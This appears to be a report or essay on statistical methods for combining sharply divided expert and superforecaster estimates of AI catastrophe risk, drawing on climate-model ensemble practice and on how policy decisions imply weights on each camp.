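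Many near-term AI forecasts are uninformative. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction. The collaboration's camps mainly disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives, so a test result from before then can fit both models equally well.

Both groups can also be wrong. The experts' median year for AI's first Olympiad gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. A result that surprises both groups is better evidence about whether either is right than about which one is, so some of the weight should move to the "none of these" entry in the list of models. Suppose that entry had a weight of 10%, with the rest split evenly between the two groups, and that it gave a gold medal by July 2025 a 30% chance. The medal would raise the entry's weight to 38%, while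 the experts would have 49% and the superforecasters 13%. The 30% is invented, as would be any doom estimate assigned to unnamed models. But leaving the entry out would treat a miss by both groups as strong support for the one that missed by less.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and most of the collaboration's questions resolve at about the same time. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would move the weights to 90/10 in the experts' favor, while a no would move them only to 52/48 in the superforecasters' favor. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a camp's accuracy about AI in 2030 should raise trust in its estimate for 2100. It is also impossible to tell how much separate evidence five correct predictions would provide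 without knowing how the answers depend on one another.

Those forecasts have to be collected in advance, because after an event people in both camps can find reasons why their model predicted it. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' predictions of AI progress over time. To help set the weights, a panel like this would also need its members' doom estimates, and enough questions on which people with high and low estimates expect different answers.

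## What should be reported when the camps stay apart?

Surveys usually report the median, but it works badly when respondents fall into two camps of nearly equal size. With eleven people at 20% and eleven at 0.12%, one more respondent would move the median to 20% or 0.12%, a 167-fold difference, depending on which camp they joined. Without that extra person, the analyst has to average the two middle answers, and must again choose between the arithmetic mean, 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds, which gives 1.7%.

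A fairly large survey can have the same problem. If 52% of all researchers belonged to the concerned camp, a random sample of 101 would still give a median of 0.12% about a third of the time.

The median of the 22 final estimates in the 2023 collaboration is 2.2%. It depends only on the highest skeptic's estimate (2%) and the lowest concerned participant's (2.4%), so it is less of a compromise than it looks. The other ten skeptics could all have said one in a billion without changing it.

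### Errors that a camp shares

The independent-error model treats 22 forecasters as 22 separate readings of one quantity. A small addition to it allows for errors that the members of a camp have in common:

$$x_{ic} = \theta + s_c + e_{ic}$$

Here $x_{ic}$ is the log odds that person $i$ in camp $c$ reports, and $\theta$ is the log odds an ideal reasoner would reach. The error $s_c$ is the same for everyone in the camp, for example because they all trust the same flawed argument, and $e_{ic}$ is the person's own error. If the shared errors have variance $\tau^2$ and the personal errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of 22 reports from two equal camps has an error variance of

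$$\frac{\tau^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{22}$$

Recruiting more people into the same two camps shrinks the second term but not the first.

The figures below are this report's own calculations. They assume that eleven people say 20% and eleven say 0.12%, that both kinds of error follow bell curves in log odds, and that every value of $\theta$ was equally likely beforehand (a "flat prior"). The size of the errors is inferred from the spread of the estimates.

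If all 22 errors are independent, the average is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in the odds. The expected probability of catastrophe is then 2.0%, and the 95% range for the ideal reasoner's probability is 0.55% to 5.1%. If all the error is shared, each camp counts as a single reading, and the average is uncertain by a factor of about 14. The expected probability is then 10.3%, and the 95% range is 0.01% to 76%.

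Cases in between depend on how much of the error variance a camp's members share:

| Share of error variance common to a camp | Equivalent number of independent people | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 11 | 2.4% |
| 25% | 6.3 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 3.7 | 4.8% |
| 75% | 2.6 | 7.1% |
| 100% | 2 | 10.3% |

You can't tell which row to use from the estimates alone. Sorting people with independent errors by their answers will produce a high group and a low group, even if the members of each group have nothing else in common. The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants partly by their answers. But the members of each camp also gave similar reasons and kept to them through eight weeks of argument, which suggests using one of the lower rows.

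The match between 10.3% and the arithmetic pool is a coincidence, because it disappears with other estimates. With camps at 40% and 0.12%, counting each camp as one reading gives 16.3%, while the arithmetic pool is 20.1%. With camps at 2% and 0.012%, the two figures are 2.0% and 1.0%.

When there are only two readings from which to estimate the size of the errors, the standard correction is to replace the bell curve with one that has much thicker tails (Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom). This raises the expected probability from 10.3% to about 21%, higher than either camp's estimate. I wouldn't take the 21% seriously as a forecast. It is that high because a flat prior and two readings that are far apart put a lot of probability on risks above 50%.

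A more skeptical prior has the opposite effect. Suppose you would have guessed 0.1% before hearing from either camp:

| Prior | All errors independent | One reading per camp |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| 0.1%, give or take two orders of magnitude | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.1%, give or take one order of magnitude | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The prior has little effect on the estimate when there are twenty-two independent readings, but it still matters when there are two. Shared error means that the forecasts contain less information than they seem to, so the answer depends more on what you already believed. This doesn't always favor a high number, and in the last row the shared-error version gives the lower estimate.

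All 22 people may also share some errors, such as from the wording of the question, and the gap between the camps wouldn't reveal them. If such an error had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, it would raise the 2.0% in the independent case to 8.6%, assuming a flat prior and no reason to think the error is more likely in one direction than the other.

### How climate scientists read disagreeing models

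Climate scientists have a similar problem, because they have to combine differing projections from a couple of dozen large climate models, built by research institutes around the world, into a single range. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) describes two ways to interpret such a collection. On the "truth-centred" reading, each model is a draw from a distribution centered on the truth. On the "statistically indistinguishable" reading, the truth is like one more draw from the same distribution as the models.

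The truth-centred reading is the noisy-signal reading with independent errors. On that reading, the average of the models gets closer to the truth as people build more of them, so a large enough collection would give nearly perfect projections without any new knowledge of the climate. On the other reading, the average also converges, but the truth stays as far from it as a typical model is.

The choice of reading makes a large difference to estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. For one set of models, the truth-centred reading gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.4°C, which few climate scientists would defend. The indistinguishable reading gives 2.1 to 4.4°C.

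For doom estimates, the indistinguishable reading supports the arithmetic pool. If the ideal reasoner's probability is like the estimate of one more forecaster from the same population, its expected value is the average of the forecasters' estimates, which is 10.1% for the two camps or 12.1% for the 22 actual answers. This argument holds even if neither camp's world model is right, but it requires the estimates to be a fair sample of the plausible values of that probability. A study that deliberately recruits eleven people from each side doesn't provide a fair sample, so the weights still need a separate justification.

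Climate scientists can check which reading fits with a rank histogram. They take a measured quantity, such as the average temperature in one region, and count how many models fall below the measured value. They repeat this for many regions and plot how often each count occurs. With 23 models, if the truth is like another draw, all 24 possible counts from 0 to 23 are equally common and the plot is flat. If each model is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the count will be between 8 and 15 about 91% of the time, so the plot has a tall hump in the middle. Peaks at both ends mean the models are too similar to one another.

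For surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure, the plots were roughly flat, with a slight hump. That is strong evidence against the truth-centred reading and suggests that the models' spread was about right or a little too wide. Collections made by running a *single* model with different settings did worse, and for some quantities their spread was too narrow. A camp of forecasters who share a world model may resemble one of these single-model collections, since its members vary the inputs but seldom the structure.

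Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, think the spread between models most likely understates the real uncertainty about the future, because the models are similar and share defects. They work out how much to widen the spread for an assumed correlation between models. In the simplest case, where the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the variance among the models is only $1-\rho$ times the true error variance, so a correlation of 0.75 would mean doubling the spread. The flat histograms are evidence against a correction that large for today's climate, but they can't rule out defects that matter only in a warmer world.

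The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, warned that climate models share systematic errors and that nobody can verify projections of future climate change. A partial substitute for verification is to treat one model as the truth and test how well the others predict the future climate it simulates. Doing this with AI risk forecasters would mostly measure how much they agree.

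Nobody can draw a rank histogram for doom, because it is one event and the ideal reasoner's probability is never observed. But the 2022 tournament included questions with numerical answers, such as the price of hydrogen, and the institute published the raw forecasts. If 169 forecasters had independent errors centered on the truth, then on 19 questions out of 20, between about 42% and 58% of them should be too low. The published medians suggest they would fail this test. The first Olympiad gold medal came earlier than both groups' medians, and hydrogen cost more than both groups' medians. But those two results are among the tournament's bigger surprises, so a proper test would use every question with a numerical answer.

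Climate scientists still rely on judgment even with so many measurements to check against, and doom estimates rest on judgment alone. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016) argue in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* that it is a mistake to take model output more or less at face value in local projections, and that subjective expert judgment should have a central role.

### The case against one number

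Some researchers would not pool the estimates. Writing about climate policy, Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that trouble combining experts' opinions should be a "warning flag" and a reason to look for a different kind of analysis. Analysts often work as if they were advising a benevolent world dictator who needs a complete calculation of costs and benefits, which requires a single number for each disputed quantity. Real governments and agencies make narrower decisions, many of which depend less on the disputed number.

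Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a stronger objection. They say there are only three ways to defend a probability to someone who doubts it. You can count similar past events, but there aren't any. You can deduce it from a theory both sides accept, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. Or you can offer a personal judgment, which in this case they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They see no reason averaging these judgments should help, since most forecasters may share the same biases. They suspect the biases push estimates upward, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research.

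Their objection is partly political. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it. No method of pooling the forecasts answers this objection, because averaging two numbers that nobody can justify doesn't make the result easier to justify.

They also argue that a good track record can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine a forecaster who always gives the true probability, and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each would need to make around 100 million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first had the better log loss, and about a trillion for us to be as sure about the Brier score.

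Those numbers assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, luck affects them equally. By my rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough on either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. That makes the test possible in principle, but the 2022 tournament had only 59 questions. So their point is mostly right, and it matters more for the log-odds pool, because using that pool requires knowing whether a skeptic's 0.12% should have been 1%.

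One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments for upward bias is weaker. They argue that because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of their range. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The best report is the mean, 0.37%, although the middle value is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. But if the three values are rival hypotheses, the law of total probability gives 0.37%.

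In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting the probability of catastrophe along with the strength of the evidence that it will happen and the strength of the evidence that it won't. For example, if you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, a reasonable estimate from those sides is a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. But the evidence guarantees only a 1/6 chance (which Lohn calls Belief) and allows for a chance as high as 4/6 (Plausibility). The gap between these two numbers measures how much you don't know.

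Lohn shows that the two camps could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and still give probabilities of 25% and 0.1%, the medians at the start of the 2023 collaboration. Each probability is the strength of the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total strength of the evidence on both sides. The skeptics would need to think there is strong evidence *against* catastrophe, about 50%, while the concerned camp would think there is hardly any evidence either way. Nobody has asked the camps how strong they think the evidence is on each side. I think the answers would be useful, since someone who has strong reasons to think we're safe and someone who has seen no good argument for doom can both give a probability of 0.1%.

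The method still doesn't solve the pooling problem. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence counts as ignorance, the standard rule gives a combined Belief of 32%. If it counts as evidence against catastrophe, the same rule gives 4.2%, the same result as multiplying their odds when the prior is 50%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

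Another option is to report the whole range. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss "imprecise" pooling, in which two people at 20% and 40% have a joint opinion of "between 20% and 40%". For the two camps this gives "between 0.12% and 20%". This range shows the disagreement, but a single person with an unfounded estimate would widen it as much as a large camp would. Bates preferred to show a full distribution of possible risks, and stressed that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. That can be true even when the average risk is much higher than 3%.

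### Decisions imply weights

Someone who refuses to pool the two camps' estimates still has to decide what to do, and the decision often implies a weighting. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting if the risk of catastrophe is above 3%, and everyone agrees on how much of the risk it would remove. A government that compares expected costs and benefits should adopt the rule if it gives the concerned camp's 20% a weight above 14.5%, and reject it if the weight is lower. A government that rejects the rule because it considers the estimates too unreliable makes the same choice as one that gives the skeptics' estimate a weight of at least 85.5%.

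Reporting a range also leaves the decision to one camp. If the government acts when any estimate in the range is high enough, the concerned camp decides, and if it waits until every estimate is high enough, the skeptics do.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities for unique events as useful in general and potentially useful for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Englander, a reader, agreed with the recommendation but asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. If nobody knows the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

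Keith's advice does work for some decisions. Whether the pool matters depends on how high the risk has to be before a policy is worth its cost:

| Worth its cost if the risk is above | Skeptics | Log-odds pool | Arithmetic pool | Concerned camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 1% | Reject | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 5% | Reject | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| 15% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Adopt |
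| 30% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In the first and last rows, the camps agree on what to do, so no pooled number is needed. In the second and fourth they disagree, but with equal weights both pools lead to the same decision. The choice of pool changes the decision only when the threshold is between 1.7% and 10.1%. The threshold for less burdensome measures, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, may well be below that range. The threshold for a long halt to AI development could be inside it or above it.

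Doom estimates also aren't quite what a policymaker needs, because they include a guess about how people will respond to the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that we would certainly deflect. The chance that it kills us is close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it. Several concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration lowered their doom estimates because governments had started to pay attention.

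It would be better to ask each camp to estimate the risk with and without a policy. Suppose the concerned camp thinks a policy would cut the risk from 20% to 15%, and the skeptics think it would cut it from 0.12% to 0.119%. Averaging the probabilities gives a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, while averaging the log odds gives about 0.3 points. The choice of average matters as much here as it did for the doom estimates, but the result now describes something the policymaker can change.

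### What a useful report contains

A report on doom estimates should begin with each camp's estimate, the spread within the camp, and the exact question participants answered. It should also say how the organizers found the participants, and whether their estimates already allowed for the chance that their world model was wrong.

The organizers should next report the weight they gave each camp and a reason for it other than the number of people in the camp. If they have no such reason, they can show the result for several weights.

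Then the report can give the pooled estimate under each reading, with the assumption behind it:

| Reading | Assumption | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses | 25% chance that the concerned camp is right | 5.1% |
| Rival hypotheses | 50% chance | 10.1% |
| Rival hypotheses | 75% chance | 15.0% |
| Noisy signals | 22 independent errors, flat prior | 2.0% |
| Noisy signals | One shared error per camp, flat prior | 10.3% |
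| Noisy signals | One shared error per camp, prior of 0.1% give or take one order of magnitude | 1.3% |

Readers who disagree with an assumption can then replace it. Someone who sees the camps as rival hypotheses and gives the concerned camp a 10% chance of being right can use the two medians to calculate their own estimate of 2.1%.
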